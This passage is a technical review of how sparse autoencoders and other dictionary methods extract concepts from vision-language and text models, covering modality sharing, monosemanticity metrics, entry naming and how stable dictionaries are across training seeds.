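Parekh and colleagues preferred Semi-NMF because it combined a good match with little overlap. The match alone is no reason to prefer it to K-means. CLIPScore differed significantly between the two methods for only two of the eight nouns they tested individually, with Semi-NMF doing better on "cat" and K-means on "cake".

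The case for Semi-NMF therefore depends on overlap, and some of the difference in overlap between methods may come from whether they subtract the mean activation. A K-means entry is the mean of a group of "dog" activations, so it contains everything that all "dog" activations share. PCA, in the software that Parekh and colleagues used, subtracts the overall mean first. Words such as "dog" can therefore appear in nearly every K-means entry and hardly any PCA entries. Subtracting the overall mean before running K-means, then decoding the resulting entries, would show how much of the overlap remains.

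PCA's poor match could also come partly from the naming step. The researchers chose an entry's example images by the size of its weight, ignoring the sign, but took its words only from the positive direction. If an axis runs from white dogs to black dogs, they could illustrate it with white dogs and call it "black". Naming the two ends separately would avoid this.

Even readable entries varied in how specific they were. In a small test on "dog" images, all images that strongly activated the "hot dog" entry showed hot dogs, and 93% of those for "black dog" showed black dogs. For "bulldog", 50% showed bulldogs, and the entry also responded to toy dogs.

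Parekh and colleagues compared layers only for the words "dog" and "cat". In early layers, the words for an entry matched its most activating images no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably at around layers 20–25 of 32, and they concluded that the multimodal structure begins to appear there. But their examples from earlier layers show that the dictionary already separated the images well, even though the words didn't fit. Since LogitLens-style decoding works badly in early layers, the later improvement may reflect how the entries were named more than when the concepts appear.

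### How sparse autoencoders differ

An SAE computes the weights with a small network instead of solving for them separately for each activation h:

$$v=\Pi\big(W(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=Uv+b$$

The matrix W is the encoder, b is an offset, and Π sets most of the weights to zero. Training adjusts W, U and b to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. SAE variants differ mainly in Π. The ReLU version removes only negative values and needs a penalty on the size of the weights to make them sparse. TopK keeps the k largest values. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, so a complicated image can use more entries than a simple one. JumpReLU removes every value below a learned threshold.

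Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared these four variants with Semi-NMF on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each method, they measured how much of the variation in the embeddings it reconstructed and how many dictionary entries it used per embedding. A useful dictionary should reconstruct embeddings well with few entries, but using fewer entries makes reconstruction harder. With the same number of entries per embedding, all four SAE variants reconstructed the embeddings better than Semi-NMF in all four models, and BatchTopK was slightly ahead of the others.

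The advantage of SAEs here must come from how well each method trains in practice. Any SAE solution of this kind also satisfies the constraints of Semi-NMF, so a perfect optimiser for Semi-NMF could do at least as well on the training data with the same number of active entries. The result is a good reason to use SAEs on large datasets, but it doesn't show that they define concepts better or that their entries are more meaningful.

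### Do images and text share concepts?

Whether a VLM uses the same concepts for images and text seems like a question about the model, but the dictionary's objective strongly affects the answer. Papadimitriou and colleagues gave each SAE entry i a modality score:

$$\text{modality}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[v_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[v_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[v_i]}$$

The score is 1 for an entry that responds only to images, 0 for one that responds only to text, and 0.5 for one that responds equally to both. In all four models, most entries were close to 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted entries by their average activation, which favours those that recur across training runs, almost all the weight went to single-modality entries.

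To test whether the concept vectors themselves separate images from text, they then projected all the embeddings onto each vector and used the result to guess whether each embedding came from an image or a caption. For many entries, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, the guesses were barely better than chance. An entry can therefore respond to only one modality even though its vector hardly distinguishes the two.

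Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the step that enforces sparsity, where a threshold can turn a small difference between images and text into an absolute one. Suppose a "dog" entry has a value of 0.5 for dog pictures and 0.3 for dog captions before that step. With a threshold of 0.4, only the pictures activate it, so its modality score is 1. With a threshold of 0.2, both activate it, and its score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

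An image entry can also be closely related to a text entry. To find such pairs, the researchers multiplied the cosine similarity of two entries' vectors by how strongly the entries activate together on matching images and captions. An image entry for surfboards, for example, was linked to a group of text entries for related descriptions. Subtracting each modality's mean before training the SAE could test how much of the separation between image and text entries comes from the constant offset between the two modalities.

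Changing the training objective alters the result even when the model and layer stay the same. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on both visual and text tokens in the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Standard SAEs treat each image patch independently, and their entries often respond to scattered patches, such as a bench and some of the grass around it. To discourage this, Liao and colleagues grouped patches into G regions using attention and distance, and added penalties to the training loss. One of them is

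$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G}s_j^g\Big)^2$$

Here N is the number of entries, and s is the square root of the number of patches in region g that activate entry j. An entry active on four patches of one region adds 2² = 4 to the sum, while an entry active on one patch in each of four regions adds 4² = 16. A further penalty encourages all patches in a region to activate the same few entries.

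The structured SAE used 180–215 entries per token instead of 256 and still reconstructed more than 99% of the variation. At layer 15, the average overlap between an entry's active patches and its best-fitting region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. That improvement is hard to interpret because the reference regions came from the same grouping procedure as the regions in the training penalty.

For each entry, Liao and colleagues asked a language model to summarise the image regions and the texts that activated it most. They called the entry multimodal if both had a clear summary, and consistent if the summaries also agreed. The last two rows below show the share of all summarised entries that are both multimodal and consistent, calculated by multiplying the two reported rates.

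| Share of entries | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal, standard SAE | 77% | 77% | 68% | 66% |
| Multimodal, structured SAE | 72% | 48% | 40% | 55% |
| Multimodal and consistent, standard SAE | 23% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Multimodal and consistent, structured SAE | 24% | 18% | 14% | 18% |

The choice of SAE affects how the multimodal share varies across layers, as well as its overall level. The share is lowest at layer 20 with the standard SAE and at layer 15 with the structured SAE. Liao and colleagues report that their method makes concepts more consistent across modalities, which is true among the multimodal entries. However, consistent multimodal concepts fell as a share of all summarised entries at three of the four layers.

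A stricter definition makes shared concepts look rare even with a standard SAE. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* examined layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model and counted an entry as multimodal only if the descriptions of its images and texts had a cosine similarity above 0.8. Only 132 of the 2,893 described entries, or about 5%, met this requirement. In a sensitivity check on 249 entries, 223 passed a threshold of 0.7, 132 passed 0.8 and 23 passed 0.9, so the shared portion ranged from 90% to 9% depending on the threshold.

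These studies don't directly contradict one another, because they cover different models and layers and use different definitions. But none of the percentages means much without the definition and training objective used to produce it.

### Are labelled concepts inside the dictionary?

If SAEs find the concepts people care about, a few SAE entries should be enough to rebuild a labelled concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) tested this on three image-only networks. The labelled concepts came from concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by people and then classify the image from those predictions.

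For each supervised concept vector w, they looked for a sparse combination of SAE entries with non-negative weights α:

$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha\ge0}\lVert w-U\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$$

The set of all such combinations is a cone in activation space. Coverage is the squared length of the rebuilt vectors divided by the squared length of the originals, so it should be close to 1 if the supervised vectors lie in the cone.

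Coverage failed a basic check because it was higher for an untrained SAE than for a trained one. On ImageNet photographs, with the image encoder DINOv2, a trained TopK SAE covered 1% of the supervised concepts, while an untrained SAE with random entries covered 87%. The untrained SAE scored higher with all three networks on both ImageNet and CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Random vectors point in many different directions, so combining enough of them can approximate almost any other vector.

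Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measured how well SAE activations predict the activations of the supervised concepts. On ImageNet with DINOv2, the trained SAE explained 77% of the variation, while the random one explained 27%. The difference was much smaller on CUB, at 86% and 77%. Much of the information about bird concepts is evidently easy to recover from random combinations of activations, so even a high score there is little evidence about individual SAE entries.

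Trained SAEs may capture the labelled concepts despite their low coverage. A concept bottleneck model calculates scores by applying its vectors to activations, so the vectors are filters in Haufe and colleagues' sense. SAE entries add up to reconstruct activations, so they are more like patterns. A concept's filter and pattern can be nearly orthogonal. Converting the supervised vectors into patterns before measuring coverage would make the comparison fairer.

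Both the type of SAE and the layer affected the result. With ResNet-50 on CUB, coverage was 25% for a TopK SAE and 73% for a standard SAE, although both predicted at least 95% of the variation in the supervised concepts. Among ResNet-50's four stages, the deepest gave the best prediction, but earlier stages scored higher when Rocchi and colleagues compared the directions of individual vectors. Which layer best matches human concepts therefore depends on the measure. The researchers did not test whether this pattern extends to VLMs.

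### Naming the entries

An SAE entry is a vector without a name, and different naming procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same dictionary. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* compares two procedures on the first 5,000 entries of one SAE. Both show a large VLM the five images that most activate an entry, with the inactive patches blacked out, and ask what the images have in common. The new procedure also gives the VLM the question and answer that accompany each image in the dataset.

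The reported improvement of up to 45% is in percentage points of match rate. The match rate is how often an entry's own description is among the n most similar to its five images, out of all the descriptions. Averaged over n from 1 to 5, it rose from 25% to 66% when measured with CLIP, and from 22% to 67% with ALIGN, another contrastive VLM.

Better descriptions probably account for part of this, but the test also favours the new procedure in other ways. The new procedure produced descriptions for only 470 visual and 132 multimodal entries, whereas the old one produced 1,391 visual descriptions. If the entries the new procedure skipped were the hardest to describe, the average would rise even without better descriptions. Each description is also ranked against fewer others. And since the test uses the same five images from which the VLM wrote the description, a description can score higher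 by including details that happen to appear in those images but have nothing to do with the entry.

In a second test, both procedures assigned entries to one of six broad categories, such as "object" or "colour". Their average scores hardly differed, at 20.8% and 22.0% with CLIP and 16.72% and 16.74% with ALIGN. The ALIGN scores are almost exactly the one sixth that uniform guessing would give, so ALIGN probably couldn't distinguish the categories at all. The CLIP scores aren't far above that level.

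Liao and colleagues found that the naming method also affects how many entries seem to have a meaning. At layer 5, a VLM asked to summarise each entry's images directly identified a concept for 66.4% of entries. The figure was 98.8% when a VLM first described each image region separately and a language model then summarised the descriptions. For one entry, the direct method found nothing in common, while the two-step method gave "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". That description was right, since the entry's texts repeatedly mentioned Big Ben. But a higher rate isn't automatically better, because a language model can always invent something that five descriptions have in common.

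Descriptions are better tested on new examples. For text descriptions, *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* asked a language model to predict whether randomly sampled sentences contained the described concept, and the model scored 0.78. A similar test for visual descriptions would use images that the VLM hadn't seen when it wrote the descriptions. Even with such tests, readable entries don't prove that training found real structure in the model. Rocchi and colleagues cite recent work in which random SAEs also scored high on automated interpretability tests.

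### Measuring whether an entry has one meaning

A monosemantic entry responds to a single concept, whereas a polysemantic one might respond to both mobile phones and rulers. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that doesn't require a name for the concept. For an entry k, they rescale its activations on a large set of images so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a is the rescaled activation and s is the cosine similarity between two images according to a separate image encoder, the monosemanticity score is

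$$\mathrm{MS}_k=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n^k a_m^k\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_n^k a_m^k}$$

An entry's score is the average similarity between images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the entry strongly. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people agreed with the score about which of two entries was more focused on one concept in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 100% when the two scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56.6% when they differed by less than 0.1, which is not much better than guessing.

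Pach and colleagues trained SAEs at five depths of CLIP's image encoder. They varied the width, expressed as a multiple of the layer's own width, and the type of SAE. Besides BatchTopK, they used Matryoshka SAEs, which also train smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own. The table shows some of the scores for the best entry in each SAE:

| CLIP layer | BatchTopK, 1× width | BatchTopK, 2× width | Matryoshka, 1× width | Matryoshka, 2× width | Both types, 64× width |
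|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Final projection | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These scores don't support any ranking of layers. With BatchTopK, layer 23 ranks first at the original width and last at twice that width. The final projection ranks last with the narrower BatchTopK SAE and first with the wider Matryoshka SAE. Most differences between layers are also too small for people to notice reliably.

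The best entries in wider SAEs score higher on monosemanticity than those in narrower ones, partly because wider SAEs have more entries to choose from. Matryoshka SAEs usually scored higher than BatchTopK SAEs of the same width but reconstructed about 2 to 3 percentage points less of the variation, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean higher monosemanticity.

Without an SAE, the best neuron scored only 0.01 at every depth. Pach and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that SAEs separate concepts, and about 90% of the entries in an SAE of the original width scored higher than the original neurons. However, the formula favours sparse activations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show parrots. Parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. An SAE entry with activation 1 on the parrots and 0 elsewhere scores 0.9. An ordinary neuron with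 activation 1 on the parrots and about 0.5 elsewhere scores around 0.0003, even though its ten most activating images are the same. SAEs may well separate concepts better, but comparing only the most activating images would be a fairer test.

The score also depends on the encoder that measures similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, calculated it with three encoders. Scores were highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, in line with the average similarity between two images, which was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. An entry that responds to images at random will score about this average, so a score of 0.5 is far above chance with DINOv3 but slightly below it with CLIP.

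The same problem affects comparisons between images and text. Liao and colleagues found scores of about 0.5 for the images and 0.87 for the texts of multimodal entries, and concluded that visual concepts are harder to separate. But if their encoder generally gives pairs of texts higher similarity scores than pairs of images, part of that gap would appear even for random entries. The average similarity for each modality could serve as a null baseline to subtract from the scores.

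Filus and Pokuciński's alternative doesn't need an outside encoder. They describe each image by the set of SAE entries that it activates more than usual. For every pair of images in which entry k is active, they divide the number of shared entries by the number of entries active in either image, then average over the pairs. If B₁ and B₂ are the two sets, the similarity of the pair is

$$\frac{|B_1\cap B_2|}{|B_1\cup B_2|}$$

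With DINOv3, this score correlated with Pach and colleagues' score at above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP, the agreement varied more. The new score doesn't depend on an encoder, but it does depend on the rest of the dictionary. If two parrot images share only one of nine active entries, their similarity is 0.11. If the SAE had learned ten copies of the parrot entry, their similarity would be 10/18, or 0.56, even though the concept would be no clearer.

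### Effects on the output

Researchers can steer a model with dictionary entries because the entries are concept vectors. Pach and colleagues attached an SAE to the vision encoder of LLaVA, set one entry to a chosen value at every visual token, and passed the reconstructed tokens to the unchanged language model. They report that this can insert a concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it. The intervention also replaces every visual token with an imperfect reconstruction, so the steered answers should be compared with those LLaVA gives when the SAE is attached but no entry is changed.

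A successful intervention shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the dictionary has divided the activations into the model's own units, since a class-mean vector pointing the same way would have a similar effect. The strength of the intervention also matters. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* set entries in LLaVA-NeXT to nearly 20 times their average activation and asked for a story about a person. The multimodal entry seemed to change the story more than the visual or textual one, but there was only one entry of each kind, and activations that strong may never occur in normal use.

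Filus and Pokuciński instead trained a linear classifier to recognise image classes from SAE activations, then removed the entries with the largest weights for a class and recorded how much accuracy fell. When the image embeddings were crowded together, as in CLIP, this drop was more closely related to their own monosemanticity score than to Pach and colleagues'. Because the researchers added the classifier themselves, the drop shows which entries carry information about a class, but not whether CLIP or any model built on it uses those entries.

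## Whether repeated dictionary runs find the same concepts

SAEs start from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same layer may learn different entries. Suppose an SAE trained on layer 10 of a language model shares only a third of its entries with one trained on layer 20. The model's concepts may have changed between the two layers, but if two SAEs trained on layer 10 also share only a third of their entries, the comparison is not evidence that they did. Likewise, a difference between two extraction methods means little unless it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of each.

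Repeated runs can differ a lot. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from text-only models, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their entries across seeds. SAEs from different seeds also differed at other layers, in two other language models and with several types of SAE. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

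### Matching two dictionaries

The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so entry 7 in one run has no special relation to entry 7 in another. Researchers therefore have to pair up the entries before they can compare them:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every entry of the first dictionary and every entry of the second.
2. Find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm does this without trying every possibility.
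3. Average the similarities of the matched pairs.

For two dictionaries with K entries each, u and u′, the result is

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(u_k,u'_{\pi(k)}\big)$$

where π is the assignment. Here is an example with three entries per run:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for an average of 0.70. Pairing A1 with its nearest neighbour, B1, would leave A2 with B2 and lower the average to (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.53. Matching every entry to its nearest neighbour, with repeats allowed, would pair both A1 and A2 with B1 and give an average of 0.73.

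The same average stability can come from different distributions of agreement. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) suggests, as a first approximation, that a stability of 0.5 means half the concepts reappear and the other half are new. But stability would also be 0.5 if every entry had a partner 60 degrees away, in which case no concept would reappear exactly.

### Common and rare concepts in SigLIP 2

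Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs, each with 4,096 entries and a different seed, on the same embeddings from the VLM SigLIP 2. The SAEs' average stability was only 0.16.

The runs agreed much more on the entries that SigLIP 2's embeddings use most. The researchers define an entry's energy as its average activation over the dataset. The 512 entries with the most energy accounted for about 99% of the total, and stability rose to 0.92 when the researchers compared only the top 512 from each run. This comparison counts those 512 entries equally and excludes the rest. A weighted average would instead multiply each matched similarity by the entry's share of the energy. In the example above, if A3 had 1% of the energy and A1 and A2 had the rest, the weighted average would be 0.80 instead of 0.70.

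The two figures imply that the other 3,584 entries hardly agree. Their matched similarities can't average more than about 0.05, or the score for the whole dictionary would be above 0.16. Random vectors of length 1 in a space with 1,000 dimensions would score higher, about 0.1, because each has thousands of candidates to match with. The paper's formula uses inner products, and its dictionaries may contain vectors shorter than 1, so short vectors for rarely used entries could explain the low score.

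This also helps reconcile the 0.92 with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which counts every entry equally. Their dictionary was 32 times larger, so it probably contained many more rare entries.

Rare entries can still be meaningful. Papadimitriou and colleagues found low-energy entries for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, while high-energy entries covered things like "red" or "two women". A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents yaks therefore can't rely on the 0.92. Energy also depends on the dataset, and a yak entry would have more energy in a collection of farm animals than in COCO.

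The researchers then varied the training data instead of the seed, using seven mixtures ranging from five images per text to five texts per image. Increasing the share of images or text produced more entries of that type. The high-energy entries appeared to stay much the same, and the researchers concluded that these don't simply reflect the data. The evidence for this is weaker than in the seed test, because it consists of two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, without scores for how well their entries match. Both tests used only final embeddings, so they can't show how stable SAEs are at the inner layers of a VLM.

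### How stability varies with depth

For inner layers, the most detailed evidence comes from text-only models. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. All of them saw the same data in the same order. For each entry in one SAE, the researchers calculated how often a similar entry appeared in the other 95:

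$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(u_i,u_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}$$

A dictionary entry counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of the entries were stable and 10% were unstable.

They also compared layers, models and dictionary sizes. The percentages for layer 7 of GPT-2 differ slightly from those above, although the settings are nominally the same.

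| Model | Layer | Unstable, 16,384 entries | Stable, 16,384 entries | Unstable, 65,536 entries | Stable, 65,536 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% | 8.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% | 5.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% | 4.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% | 4.9% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% | 46.8% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% | 11.4% | 45.6% |
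| Gemma-2 2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% | 2.1% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% | 2.0% | 50.9% |

Run-to-run variation at one layer doesn't reliably predict variation at another. With the smaller dictionary, GPT-2 has seven times as many unstable entries at layer 4 as at layer 10. The ranking of layers by stability can also change with dictionary size. In Pythia-160M, layer 7 has the smallest share of unstable entries when the dictionary has 16,384 entries, but by far the largest when it has 65,536.

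More training reduced the unstable share of entries in GPT-2, but it levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. A ReLU SAE with about as many active entries as the TopK SAE had only 0.3% unstable entries, but it explained less of the variation in the activations (83%, compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs.

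Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable entries damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word prediction much less than removing random stable ones. They removed four times as many unstable entries because those were active less often. Many unstable entries responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas stable entries more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns.

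### Different vectors, same subspace

Two runs can disagree on every concept vector and still find the same subspace, which is the set of all vectors one can build from weighted sums of the entries. Suppose the first run finds three vectors along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and the second run finds

$$b_1=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad b_2=\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad b_3=\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

One run's entries lie along the axes, while the other's have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The highest cosine similarity between entries from the two runs is 0.67, so by the 0.7 threshold the runs have no entry in common. But weighted sums of either set can produce any vector in the space.

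The two sets aren't interchangeable for an SAE. Rebuilding the first axis from the second set requires (2b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃)/3, which uses three entries instead of one and includes a negative weight, which SAEs don't allow. If the model's activations usually lie along single axes, sparsity will favour the first set. The choice is much less clear when many concepts share a few dimensions, because many different sets of vectors then fit the activations about equally well.

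Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained from different seeds find the same concepts, using artificial activations built from 100 known vectors in 32 dimensions. Eighty vectors pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Dictionary entries for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the subspace these entries spanned was more similar across runs than expected by chance.

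For GPT-2, they took the main directions of the unstable entries in run A and measured how much of the unstable entries X in run B these directions capture:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert P_A X_B\rVert^2}{\lVert X_B\rVert^2}$$

Projections onto the subspace from run A accurately described the unstable dictionary entries of other runs, so those entries seem to occupy a shared region of activation space even though the individual vectors differ.

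That region is large, though. The unstable entries had an effective dimension of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a random vector's squared length, so a high overlap isn't remarkable. More convincingly, a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable entries by their vectors in one run did almost as well on another run. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that every unstable entry arises from a shared subspace.

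### Does removing a matched entry have the same effect?

Two dictionary entries with closely matching vectors may still do different things, since they may be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared the effects of removing each one. The experiments used only image encoders, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP.

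Li subtracted an entry's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Li then did the same with the matching entry from another seed, which gave a change δ′. The error, summed over a set of images, is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass. Each setting had five SAEs. Li sampled 128 entries from each SAE and matched each entry to one in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

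| Encoder and layer | Entries per SAE | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |

Li used the second setting to develop the test and the other three to evaluate it. In those three, no pair passed when the second SAE had random concept vectors or when Li shuffled the matches between trained entries, so pairs are unlikely to pass by chance.

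In DINOv2, dictionary entries from later layers transferred better between seeds than those from earlier layers, but halving the dictionary size changed the pass rate about as much as moving from layer 6 to layer 11. The SAEs at layer 6 also had 552 active entries per token, compared with 76 for the smaller dictionaries at layer 11. This higher number of active entries could partly explain the low pass rate at layer 6.

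Li also calculated the error at the edited layer itself, before any later processing. It depends on three quantities: the cosine c between the two concept vectors, the cosine ρ between the entries' activations across image tokens, and the ratio r of their overall activation strengths:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}}=1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

For given c and ρ, this error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Two entries with a cosine of 0.7, the threshold in Gerasimov and colleagues' study, can't get the error that low even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. A cosine of 0.95 isn't enough either if ρ is only 0.7.

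In the three evaluation settings, the error at the edited layer predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs, compared with up to 86 for a rule based on the similarity of the entries' vectors. Li added the edited-layer measure after seeing the first results, but it kept its advantage on new images and new entries. It can't fully replace measuring the output, because one pair repeatedly passed at the edited layer and failed at the output. On a fresh set of images, that pair's error was 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output.

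### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

Instead of only measuring instability, one can try to reduce it by restricting the dictionary. Fel and colleagues proposed Archetypal SAEs, which they tested on image encoders. An ordinary SAE can place its concept vectors anywhere. An Archetypal SAE builds each one as a weighted average of real activations, so that it can't point in a direction unrelated to the data. Since using all the activations would be too expensive, the researchers first summarised them with K-means as 32,000 cluster centres c. A relaxed version adds a small correction λ:

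$$u_k=\sum_i w_{ki}\,c_i+\lambda_k,\qquad w_{ki}\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_{ki}=1,\quad \lVert\lambda_k\rVert\le\delta$$

A larger δ lets the vectors move further away from the averages, which improves the reconstruction.

On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a stability of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and both explained about 89% of the variation. But the restriction also raised coherence from 0.73 to 0.97. Coherence usually means the highest similarity between two entries of the same dictionary, so at least some entries became nearly redundant.

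Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes from the starting point. In the public implementation, every run begins with the same cluster centres as its concept vectors, so two dictionaries are identical before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from different random vectors. Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary SAE from the same cluster centres and tested it on DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits and on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a text-only model. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average matched similarity, so lower means more stable.

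| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variation explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variation explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the same start, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the Archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. Brzozowski and Chung also gave Archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia. The runs became more similar during training, but after 50 million tokens the distance between them was still about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. They call convergence during training "stabilization" to distinguish it from agreement present from the start.

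A fixed starting point may be enough for someone who only needs a repeatable dictionary, but agreement between runs with the same starting point is poor evidence that the data determine the concepts. The loss in reconstruction quality from Archetypal SAEs is less certain, because the experiments used few settings and Fel and colleagues found almost no loss on their much larger image dataset. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstructions from Archetypal SAEs on text.

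Brzozowski and Chung point out a second problem, with the similarity score itself. If all activations share a large offset, vectors close to the data have similar directions regardless of what they represent. The average similarity between different cluster centres was 0.30 in DINOv2 and 0.36 in Pythia, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation. The same effect may have raised the similarity of 0.92 for SigLIP 2, since its image and text embeddings each occupy a narrow region and many high-energy entries point along the direction that separates them. An offset like those in DINOv2 and Pythia couldn't produce 0.92 by itself, but the average similarity between unmatched high-energy entries would show how much the offset contributes in SigLIP 2.

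### Stable, true and useful

A dictionary entry is stable if it reappears when the training is repeated. It is true if it corresponds to something the model itself represents as a unit, and useful if it helps with a task such as reconstructing activations or steering. An entry can have one of these properties without the others. PCA normally finds the same axes every time it runs on the same data, but in Parekh and colleagues' captioning model its entries matched the images less well than those from K-means or Semi-NMF.

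Measuring stability can still help identify dictionaries that only look meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well, but few entries were stable across seeds. But an entry with low stability can still be useful. When the researchers built a new SAE from the most stable entries of many runs and trained it briefly, some of its entries became less stable, presumably because changing them improved the reconstruction.

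Testing whether a dictionary finds the true concepts requires knowing what it should contain. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether single dictionary entries could be used to identify which objects were present. On DINOv2, the relaxed Archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and a TopK SAE 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56–80% of the time, depending on the size of the set, which makes the 81% less impressive. Convex-NMF, another dictionary method, scored only 76% on this test, although it was the most stable method in the main comparison on DINOv2.

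## Following one concept from layer to layer

Even if repeated runs find the same "dog" vector at layer 10, comparing it with the "dog" vector at layer 20 isn't straightforward. Cosine similarity only works on vectors of the same size, and layers can differ in size. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the vision encoder's layers differ in size from the language model's.

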